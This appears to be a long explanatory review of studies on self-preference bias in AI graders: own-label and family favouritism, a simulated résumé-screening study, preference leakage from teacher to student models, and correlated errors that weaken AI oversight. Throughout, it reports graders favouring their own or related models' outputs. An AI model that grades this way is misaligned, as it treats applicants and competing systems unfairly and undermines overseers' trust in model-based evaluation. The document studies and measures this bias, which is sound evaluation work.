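In the first round, the graders saw no labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the gap could reflect their quality rather than self-preference. After adjusting for the quality of each selection and the severity of each grader, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. The average dropped to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

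Dropping two graders after seeing their scores could make the result look better than it is. But the researchers also analyzed all ten, letting the effect vary by grader, and again found no significant self-preference on average. They did find large differences between graders, so the average doesn't show that each one is fair.

For the second round, the researchers paired a grader's own selections with another model's selections that the grader had scored almost equally when it saw no labels. The grader then scored them again under the label "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the grader's own than when labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true, and the real author had no detectable effect on the score.

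All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the first round, six graders both raised their scores for text labeled as their own and lowered them for text labeled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Familiar wording cannot explain this, because the text was identical under both labels.

A follow-up with 90 research proposals written entirely by the models found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Panickssery and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, but there was no clear effect in the other collection or for Llama 2.

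These results are a good reason to hide names, which takes almost no effort. Evaluators may also need to remove less obvious labels. Some systems have a model review and improve a draft that the instructions identify as its own. Showing the answer as the grader's previous reply in a conversation history could have the same effect.

Hiding names still leaves the style of each answer visible. The first round found no self-preference, but its task involved no writing, and GPT-4 could often identify its own summaries from the text alone. The graders in the Yang and Roytburg experiments saw no names either, and some of them still favoured their own answers. An evaluator could have another model rewrite every answer to disguise the style, but would then face the difficulty that Zheng and colleagues raised in 2023. Blinding removes one cause of self-preference, and the evaluator still has to test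 for the rest.

### The hiring study

Most of these experiments use short tasks with little at stake. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies a setting where self-preference could keep someone from getting a job. Applicants use AI models to polish their résumés, and employers use AI models to screen them, so a model may grade its own writing without anyone planning it.

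The researchers took 2,245 real résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several models write a new one based on the rest. They kept the new summaries within the usual length of the human ones, because AI graders tend to favour longer text. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries, its own and either the human one or another model's. The candidate's experience and qualifications were the same in both versions.

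Xu and colleagues' basic measure of bias is the rate at which a grader picks its own summaries minus the rate at which it picks the alternative. A grader that picks its own summary in 84 percent of pairs and the human one in 16 percent has a bias of 68 percent. After controlling for quality, they reported biases of 67 to 82 percent against human-written summaries across the major models, with GPT-4o above 80 percent.

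They controlled for quality in two ways. A statistical model adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, and a panel of 18 people recruited online each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Measurable features capture only part of what makes a summary good. The panel made 540 comparisons, covered only three of the models, and judged how well the text was written, which may differ from what an employer wants.

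The models were much less consistent in preferring their own summaries to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 69 percent against Llama 3.3 70B but by 28 percent against GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had no consistent preference for their own.

This difference suggests that some of the bias against human text comes from graders favoring machine-written prose in general. That would produce a large gap in scores between a model's writing and a person's, and a small or erratic gap between two models. If so, an employer who switched to an unrelated grader would still put people who write their own résumés at a disadvantage. Leaderboards and most safety tests use graders to compare models with each other, so the weaker and less consistent results are the relevant ones there.

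Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés. If 20 percent of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 25 to 32 percent of those written with the employer's model would. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from a simulation, not employers' records, and they don't show how candidates who used a different model would have fared.

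The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content. The second was a majority vote between the original grader and smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. Across the models they tested, these remedies cut the bias against human text by 17 to 63 percent. A 63 percent cut would still leave a bias of 82 percent at about 30 percent. Voting also has a drawback, since smaller models may be worse at telling a good summary from a bad one.

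Asking the grader to reason before giving a verdict, another common suggestion, is less dependable. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised self-preference slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some graders but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Because a remedy's effect can depend on the grader, an evaluator who wants to keep a self-grader has to measure its bias again after applying the remedy.

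## Four model families that grade one another

A ban on self-grading would still let a model grade other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI graders favour answers from their own family, using a tournament in which no model graded its own output. They found this preference in all four families. They also found that the most obvious test for it mostly measures which family writes the best answers.

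### The tournament

The four families were Llama 3.1 (from Meta), Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), Gemma 2 (Google) and Yi 1.5 (the Chinese company 01.AI), all of which anyone can download. The researchers used a large and a small model from each family and took 194 prompts from three public collections of chatbot requests. For each prompt, they paired the families' answers in all six possible ways. A grader from each family then compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, for a total of 9,312 verdicts (194 × 6 × 2 × 4).

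An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. If a grader picked a different winner after the swap, both answers got 0.5. The average of these scores is P(j, c), the support that a grader from family j gave to answers from family c. The two answers in each pairing split one point, and each family appears in three of the six pairings, so a grader's four averages always add up to 6 ÷ 3 = 2. So a lenient grader cannot give every family high marks, which removes differences in severity from the results.

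### Rows and columns

The researchers broke each average into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, 0.5, and a_j is the grader's severity, which is zero in this design. b_c is the strength of family c's answers, as measured by all four graders, and γ_jc is the extra support that grader j gives family c beyond what these terms explain. Family preference is γ_jc when the grader and the answers come from the same family.

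The natural test is to look along one grader's row and ask whether it supports its own family more than the others. The Qwen grader gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other three families' answers 0.460 on average, an apparent bias of 0.160. But this difference contains both b and γ:

row difference = 4/3 × (b + γ)

The 4/3 appears because the comparison is with the other three families, not the average of all four. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the tournament, so even a fair Qwen grader would have preferred them.

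The remedy is to keep the answers fixed and change the grader, which means comparing down a column. The other three graders gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average. The lift, or extra support from the family's own grader, is therefore 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. The strength of the answers is the same whoever grades them, so b cancels:

column difference = 4/3 × γ

The correction removes more than half of Qwen's apparent bias but increases Yi's. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other graders gave them only 0.421, so Yi's lift is also 0.076. This lift was hidden because Yi's answers were the weakest in the tournament, and the extra support only brought them about level with the rest, which the Yi grader gave 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

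| Family | Support from its own grader | Same grader's average for other families | Row difference | Other graders' average for this family | Column difference (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

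(Llama's lift differs from the subtraction by 0.001 because of rounding.)

A tester who relied on row differences would have removed the Qwen grader and kept the Yi grader, although both favored their own family by the same amount. Across the four families, the row difference correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers, so it mostly reflected answer quality.

### How much of the lift is favouritism

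Averaged over the four families, the lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size. Part of the preference seems to come from familiarity, since text from related models was easier for the graders to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 percent.

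The researchers also had three annotators with graduate training in language technology compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped one annotator whose labels agreed poorly with the others', under criteria they had set in advance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Adding their shared verdicts to the statistical model hardly changed the estimated family preference, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. This is some reassurance that quality does not explain the effect, but the two annotators often disagreed, so their labels could miss a moderate difference in quality.

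The graders were not very reliable either, since swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons. Random inconsistency alone cannot explain a rate that high. A grader that picks one answer with probability p, regardless of order, will give conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A higher rate means that the order is affecting the grader's choices. The Gemma grader reversed its verdict in 78.8 percent of pairs, about the rate expected if it chose the first answer 88 percent of the time regardless of content.

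Using both orders stops this habit from favouring any family. It also weakens the measurement, because a pair whose verdict flips with the order counts as 0.5 for each side, which erases any real preference the grader had. Among pairs where the order made no difference, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure is not a better estimate, because it leaves out more than half the comparisons and gives more weight to consistent graders such as Qwen than to inconsistent ones such as Gemma.

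Differences in the graders' ability could also explain the apparent self-preference in two of the families. The other graders scored Yi at 0.421, so a Yi grader that was guessing, and scored every family near 0.5, would appear to lift its own by about 0.08, almost exactly the lift in the table. Qwen could be the reverse case. Its grader was the steadiest of the four, and a grader that separates good answers from bad more sharply will give more support to the strongest family, whether or not that family is its own. The researchers' regressions can't test this explanation because they adjust for quality but assume that every grader responds to it equally. Ability does not explain Gemma's result, because the Gemma grader scored its own family above 0.5 even though that family was below average. It also explains Llama's poorly, since Llama's answers were close to average and a grader's ability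 makes little difference to the scores of an average family.

A near-repeat of the experiment supports some caution about the results for individual families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models compare feedback on short stories, some of it from smaller models of the same families. By the same column comparison, the Gemma grader was 3.8 points more favourable to its own family than the other graders were, and the Llama grader 2.6 points, but the Qwen grader was 2.8 points less favourable. Stahl and colleagues gave no margins of error, so these small differences may be noise. Still, a Qwen grader that favoured its family by 7.6 points on chatbot requests did not favour it on story feedback, which is a reason to test a grader on the task it will mark.

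### Compared with the gaps on a leaderboard

A lift of 6.7 points matters most when chatbots have similar scores. Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps between adjacent chatbots in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often an AI grader prefers their answers. In May 2026 the median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps.

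The comparison is only about scale, because support in a four-family tournament is a different quantity from a win rate on AlpacaEval, and the researchers did not re-rank the leaderboard. Averaging several graders would dilute the effect, but it would not make a family tie harmless in a close race. If one grader in a panel of three gave its relatives 6.7 points more than the other two did, the average would rise by about 2.2 points, still twice the median gap.

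The researchers also compared other panels with a balanced panel that had a grader from each family. A panel in which one grader shared a family with one of the two contestants reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because dropping one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes.

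### Human scores as the reference

The column comparison measures a grader against other graders, whereas *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon Web Services, measured graders against people. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source.

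The researchers fitted this model to the grades:

grade = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·[own answer] + λ_F·[same family] + η_d + error

S is the average human score for the answer. The terms δ_j and β_j describe grader j's general leniency and how closely its grades follow the human scores, α is a constant, and η_d adjusts for the quality being rated. Each expression in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if not. So γ_j is the bonus a grader gives its own answers, and λ_F is the bonus it gives to other models in its family, both after allowing for what people thought of the answers. (This γ_j is a self-preference term and not the γ of the tournament.)

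In one of the researchers' examples, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the grader gives a rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Because each grader has its own β, this method allows for the differences in ability that could have distorted the Qwen and Yi results.

GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models in their families than the human ratings warranted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral graders showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the size of the self-preference the researchers found.

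Agreement between the human annotators was low after accounting for chance (0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), partly because nearly all the scores were high. If the human scores are a noisy measure of quality, the statistical model adjusts for quality too little, which makes strong families look favoured and weak ones look penalised. This is a concern because the two weakest models in the study were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The GPT and Claude preferences remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models' answers, and when they separately replaced the human scores with ratings from graders of other families.

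### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

Awuni and colleagues found that the Llama grader favoured its own family, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Llama graders did not. The first study used Llama 3.1 and the second used Llama 3, which are closely related, so the difference in version is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Llama's lift of 3.4 points was the weakest in the tournament, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0. When the smaller graders were rerun at full numerical precision, the lift was 3.1 points and its interval reached zero. An effect of that size is easy to miss when most grades fall within a tenth of the scale. Choosing between two answers also forces a grader to pick one even when it might have scored both the same.

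The reference point may also matter, because the tournament measures the Llama grader against the Qwen, Gemma and Yi graders. If those three underrated Llama's answers, a Llama grader that agreed perfectly with human readers would still have shown a lift, whereas *Play Favorites* would have recorded no bias in it.

The kind of task probably contributes too. In *Play Favorites*, Llama 3 8B was harsh towards itself mainly on faithfulness. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a similar split in Meta's later Scout and Maverick models. They used a ratio that is above 1 when a grader wrongly credits models from its own family more readily than other models. On programming problems, Scout and Maverick both had a ratio of 1.20. On health questions, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.72, so both were stricter with their own family.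 A rule that presumed bias from the family name would therefore be right about the programming results but wrong about the health results.

### Models that share parts

A family name is also an unreliable guide to which models are related. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models that work with both images and text. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each also scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

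To separate preference from quality, the researchers averaged each grader's scores for each caption writer. They then standardised the averages by grader, to remove differences in severity, and again by caption writer, to remove differences in quality. The adjusted scores show whether a grader scored a particular writer higher or lower than other graders did. All twelve graders scored their own captions higher, whether or not the human captions were included.

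Four of the twelve models contain a Qwen language model, but Alibaba released only one of them; the other three are Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. When the four models graded one another, nine of the twelve scores were above the baseline, the second-highest number among the 495 possible groups of four. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since about six of the twelve would be above the baseline by chance.

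Shared lineage also seemed to matter. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts. Koyama and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no declared tie, strongly favoured each other. They could not explain this because OpenAI does not disclose how it built GPT-4o.

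A rule that excluded graders from the same company would have let Eagle2 grade Qwen and GPT-4o grade DeepSeek-VL2. A rule based on shared components would have barred Eagle2 from grading Qwen, but would still have let GPT-4o grade DeepSeek-VL2.

Double standardisation makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. Qwen's preference for its own captions was 0.49 on this scale. When the researchers removed LLaVA-1.5, which had given Qwen an unusually low score, Qwen's figure rose to 0.93, even though the Qwen grader's scores had not changed.

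### Newer graders

The four families in the tournament date from 2024, and *Play Favorites* used grades from November of that year. Evaluators now use much more capable graders, which may be better at recognising quality but have also had different training. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one.

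On average, a grader placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. Graders placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. The second figure mixes self-preference with family preference, and the researchers did not separate them, but the two averages allow a rough estimate. Let s be the number of places by which a grader raises its own answer, compared with unrelated graders, and t the number by which it raises its sibling's. The family figure averages the two, and the own-answer figure compares a grader with seven others, one of which is the sibling:

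(s + t)/2 = 1.27 and s − t/7 = 1.22

These give s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2. If every combination of grader and answer counted equally, graders favoured their sibling almost as much as themselves, and banning only self-grading would have left most of the favouritism in place.

The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B's own answers to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The study also shows why severity has to be removed first. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other graders did. Its scores for those answers were still 0.75 points lower than theirs on a five-point scale, because it graded every model strictly. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the researchers published, so some graders may have ranked their own family's answers more accurately than the other graders did.

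Other tests of recent models found less bias. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For task accuracy, each grader gave its own family's output five or six points more (out of 100) than the other grader did, but they gave Claude's output identical scores and produced the same ranking. For the quality of the descriptions, the Gemini grader gave higher scores than the GPT grader to GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the gap was largest for GPT.

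### A bias that every grader shares

Column comparisons cannot detect a bias that all the graders share. In the tournament model, the values of γ for each family add up to zero across the graders by definition. If all four graders overrated Llama's answers by five points, all five points would go into b, the strength of Llama's answers, and no grader would show a lift. Koyama and colleagues' double standardisation also removes a shared preference, as does comparing an answer's rank with the average rank outside graders give it.

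Length is a likely example. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling the length of an answer improved its rank by 1.31 places on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. Longer medical answers may be more complete. But if graders reward length for its own sake, a developer whose models write long answers has an advantage with every grader on the panel. Excluding that developer's own grader would not remove the advantage, and comparing that grader with the others would not reveal it.

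For the same reason, a lift does not show which grader's scores are wrong. The Gemma grader gave Gemma's answers 0.543, and the others gave them 0.459. The tournament data cannot show whether the Gemma grader scored them too high or the other three scored them too low.

Human scores can reveal a bias that graders share, as long as people don't have it too. The statistical model in *Play Favorites* assumes that graders and people have the same preferences about everything except authorship. If a grader scores long answers higher than people do, and its own answers are short, its preference for length will hide part of its favouritism towards its own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested for this by adding length to their model, and the results hardly changed. An evaluator would need a similar check for each preference that might matter, such as tone, formatting or readiness to refuse,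 and could only check the ones they thought of.

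## Graders and the models trained on their output

A company can train its model on text from another company's model. The two models then share a lineage but not a developer, so a rule against graders from the same company would not cover them. In the main experiment on this subject, shared lineage biased graders more than membership in the same model family did.

### How a teacher's preferences reach its student

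Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied graders that score "student" models trained on a "teacher" model's output. They suspected that a student picks up its teacher's style and formatting, and that a grader related to the teacher scores the student too highly as a result. They distinguished three relationships between grader and teacher: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. None of these requires any link between the grader's developer and the student's.

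The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and graders. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses another model's output. The teachers then compared answers from student models that shared a base model but had different teachers, using two sets of chatbot questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

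Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of teacher i's student when model j is the grader. The preference leakage score for two teachers is:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

where AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o grades, and 40 percent of the time when Gemini grades. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10 ÷ 50 = 20 percent. If there are no ties, the sum for Gemini's student comes out the same, so the score is 20 percent.

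Like the column comparison in the four-family tournament, this method keeps the answers fixed and changes the grader. A stronger student alone therefore cannot create a positive score, but it can enlarge one. For example, if the two graders give the stronger student 85 and 75 percent, the score is about 16 percent, even though the graders differ by only 10 points.

Every large score involves Gemini. The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6 percent with Mistral students and 27.9 percent with Qwen students, and those for Llama and Gemini were 16.4 and 21.9 percent. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1 and 1.7 percent. A score near zero shows only that GPT-4o and Llama rated the students alike. This would happen if both graders were fair, but also if they shared a preference for something both students had learned.

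Li and colleagues then varied the tie, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Grader's tie to the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the grader's output, and taught with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The teacher learned from the grader's output, and taught with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
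| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training text for a fresh Mistral model, and the researchers did the same with Gemini. The grader favoured the new model almost as much as one trained directly on the grader's own answers. Graders from the teacher's family, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, showed much less favouritism. Part of that drop may be because they are weaker models, since a grader that chooses less consistently will produce a lower score regardless of its bias.

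The score also depends on how the student learns. The 23.6 percent figure comes from students trained to imitate their teacher's answers. When the teacher only chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the student towards its choices, the score was 5.2 percent. When they only put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, it was −2.7 percent. A developer that uses a grader to choose between answers in training may therefore pass on the grader's preferences less strongly than one that trains a model to imitate the grader's text. When the training data mixed the teacher's text with other text, the score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no clear threshold below which it vanished.

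### Style without recognition

The graders did not need to recognise their students to favour them. When asked whether a single answer came from its student, GPT-4o was right 41.0 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On pairs of answers, it was right 52.0 percent of the time. But a small classifier that the researchers trained on the students' answers identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, so the text contains traces of the teacher that an evaluator cannot find by asking the grader.

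To learn which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers before grading. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent when the rewrite removed the original style, and to 9.8 percent when it removed the formatting. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score only from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent. Style and formatting seem to account for part of the preference, although a rewrite by a small model can also change how good an answer is.

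Leakage scores compare graders with each other, so they cannot show which grader is wrong. To find out, the researchers compared GPT-4's choices with existing human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model they counted as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose the student's at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than it made the opposite error.

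Neither rewriting the answers (18.7 points) nor adding an instruction to the prompt (18.3) helped here. Asking for reasoning first reduced the difference slightly, to 15.6. Only adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3. The human comparison makes a real bias more likely but does not prove that training on GPT-4's output caused it. GPT-4 may favour long or tidy answers from any source, and the models trained on its output may happen to write that way.

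Such ties are easy to overlook. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, GPT-4 was choosing between a model trained on its output and one that was not. It may well have chosen correctly, since LLaMA's answer was repetitive. Li and colleagues also compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 grades, with those on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Four models are too few to show a pattern, and the two leaderboards differ in more than their graders.

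### Text that a grader finds predictable

One explanation for why a grader would favour a student model it cannot recognise is familiarity. The student learned to imitate the grader, so its text is predictable to the grader, and graders may overrate predictable text whoever wrote it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena conversations, where people had already chosen between two models' answers. For each of six graders, they calculated the perplexity of both answers (lower means more predictable) and grouped the pairs by the difference. They compared how often the grader and the human voters chose a given answer in each group. Four of the six graders favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

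They next split the pairs by whether the grader had written one of the answers. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six graders chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so for those four, authorship seemed to have no effect beyond predictability. Several Llama models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

The account remains untested on GPT-4, which had the most self-preference of the eight models Wataoka and colleagues measured, because they could not obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 94.5 percent of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 percent of those where they preferred the rival's. This 52-point gap probably overstates the bias. The voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so many of the other 278 may have been close calls or careless votes,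 where a fair grader would also side with GPT-4 fairly often.

Awuni and colleagues extended the idea from a model's own text to text from its family. In their tournament, graders gave answers from their own family a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token (a word or part of a word), compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. These figures correspond to a probability of about 50 percent for a typical token in a same-family answer and 25 percent in another family's answer. When the researchers added this advantage to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

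The calculation does not show that predictability causes 61 percent of family preference, and Awuni and colleagues do not claim that it does. A common cause could produce the same numbers. For example, a developer might train a family of models both to write in numbered lists and to score such lists highly. Lists written by one model would then be predictable to the family's graders and receive high scores from them, even if predictability had no effect on the score. Predictable text may also be better text, since a capable model is likely to assign a low probability to a garbled or mistaken sentence. In addition, adding a variable to this type of statistical model can change the other coefficients even when the variable explains none of the effect. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

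A convincing test would vary how predictable an answer is to the grader without changing its quality. The rewriting experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it changed style and format rather than varying predictability directly, and its two trials gave conflicting results.

Log-probabilities are still a useful warning sign for evaluators, whatever role they play in causing bias. If one contestant's text is twice as predictable to a grader as everyone else's, the evaluator has reason to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones. But measuring predictability requires access to the grader's log-probabilities, which are often unavailable for the commercial models most popular as leaderboard graders.

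### Graders that make the same mistakes

A grader can also overrate a model without preferring its style. If both would give the same wrong answer to a question, the grader is likely to mark that answer correct. Hiding the model's name or rewording its answer cannot prevent this.

To study the problem, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that does not simply reward accuracy. Two models that each get 90 percent of questions right will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure, called CAPA, removes this expected overlap:

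κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 60 percent accurate on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.38. If the models actually agree 60 percent of the time, κ is about 0.36. A κ of 0 means unrelated errors, and 1 means identical answers. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

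The researchers asked each of 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure every model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. In the other form, 39 models answered in their own words, and nine graders marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Qwen 2.5 7B had been right less often on the multiple-choice form (41 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Llama).

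All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own. The raw correlation averaged 0.84, but much of that arises because accurate models resemble capable graders and also deserve high scores. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for the two Gemma 2 graders and Llama 3.1 8B, and all were statistically significant. The pattern also appeared with models from outside the grader's own family.

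Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to a grader without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Accuracy on the multiple-choice form is also an imperfect measure of the quality of free-text answers. If it understates how well some models answer in free text, those models' similarity to a good grader may reflect quality that the adjustment for accuracy missed.

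The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend holds, an evaluator who replaces a grader with one from another company will gain less independence as models improve.

### Auditing dependence between models

The April 2026 paper *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* looks for the same problem in newer models, and tries to link it directly to grading errors. Its main measure counts how often two models fail together beyond what the difficulty of the questions would predict:

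BEI = average of a × (Y₁Y₂ − p₁p₂)

For each question, Y₁Y₂ is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, p₁ and p₂ are their expected failure rates at that level of difficulty, and a is the share of other models that answer correctly. The weight a makes joint failures count more on questions that most other models answer correctly. If 90 percent of other models answer correctly and each of the two has a 10 percent chance of failing, a joint failure contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.89. If 10 percent answer correctly and each of the two has a 90 percent chance of failing, a joint failure contributes 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.02. A second measure, CIG, tracks how often two failing models pick the same wrong option, adjusted for how popular that option was among other models.

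The researchers applied both measures to 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek families, using 1,000 questions on biology and psychology. They found dependence within families, especially Llama, but also among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three competing companies, and between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers suggest shared training material and similar training methods as possible reasons, but their data cannot identify the cause.

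They then had three graders (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini) mark the models' answers to 1,000 other questions, on law and business. For each grader and model, they calculated how much less reliable the grader's "correct" verdicts were for that model than for all models together. For example, if 90 percent of the answers a grader accepts are right overall, but only 80 percent of those it accepts from one model are, the loss is 10 points. This loss correlated with dependence at 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG. On a separate mathematics test with 14 of the models, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. An ordinary correlation between the grader's failures and the model's barely predicted the loss.

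Even so, the quality confound may affect this result. A grader might accept 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, about 97 percent of its accepted answers will be right. If a model is right half the time, 76 percent of them will be. The grader favours neither model, but its verdicts are less reliable for the weaker one. If weak models also tend to show more dependence on the graders, some of the correlation would appear even if dependence didn't affect the grades.

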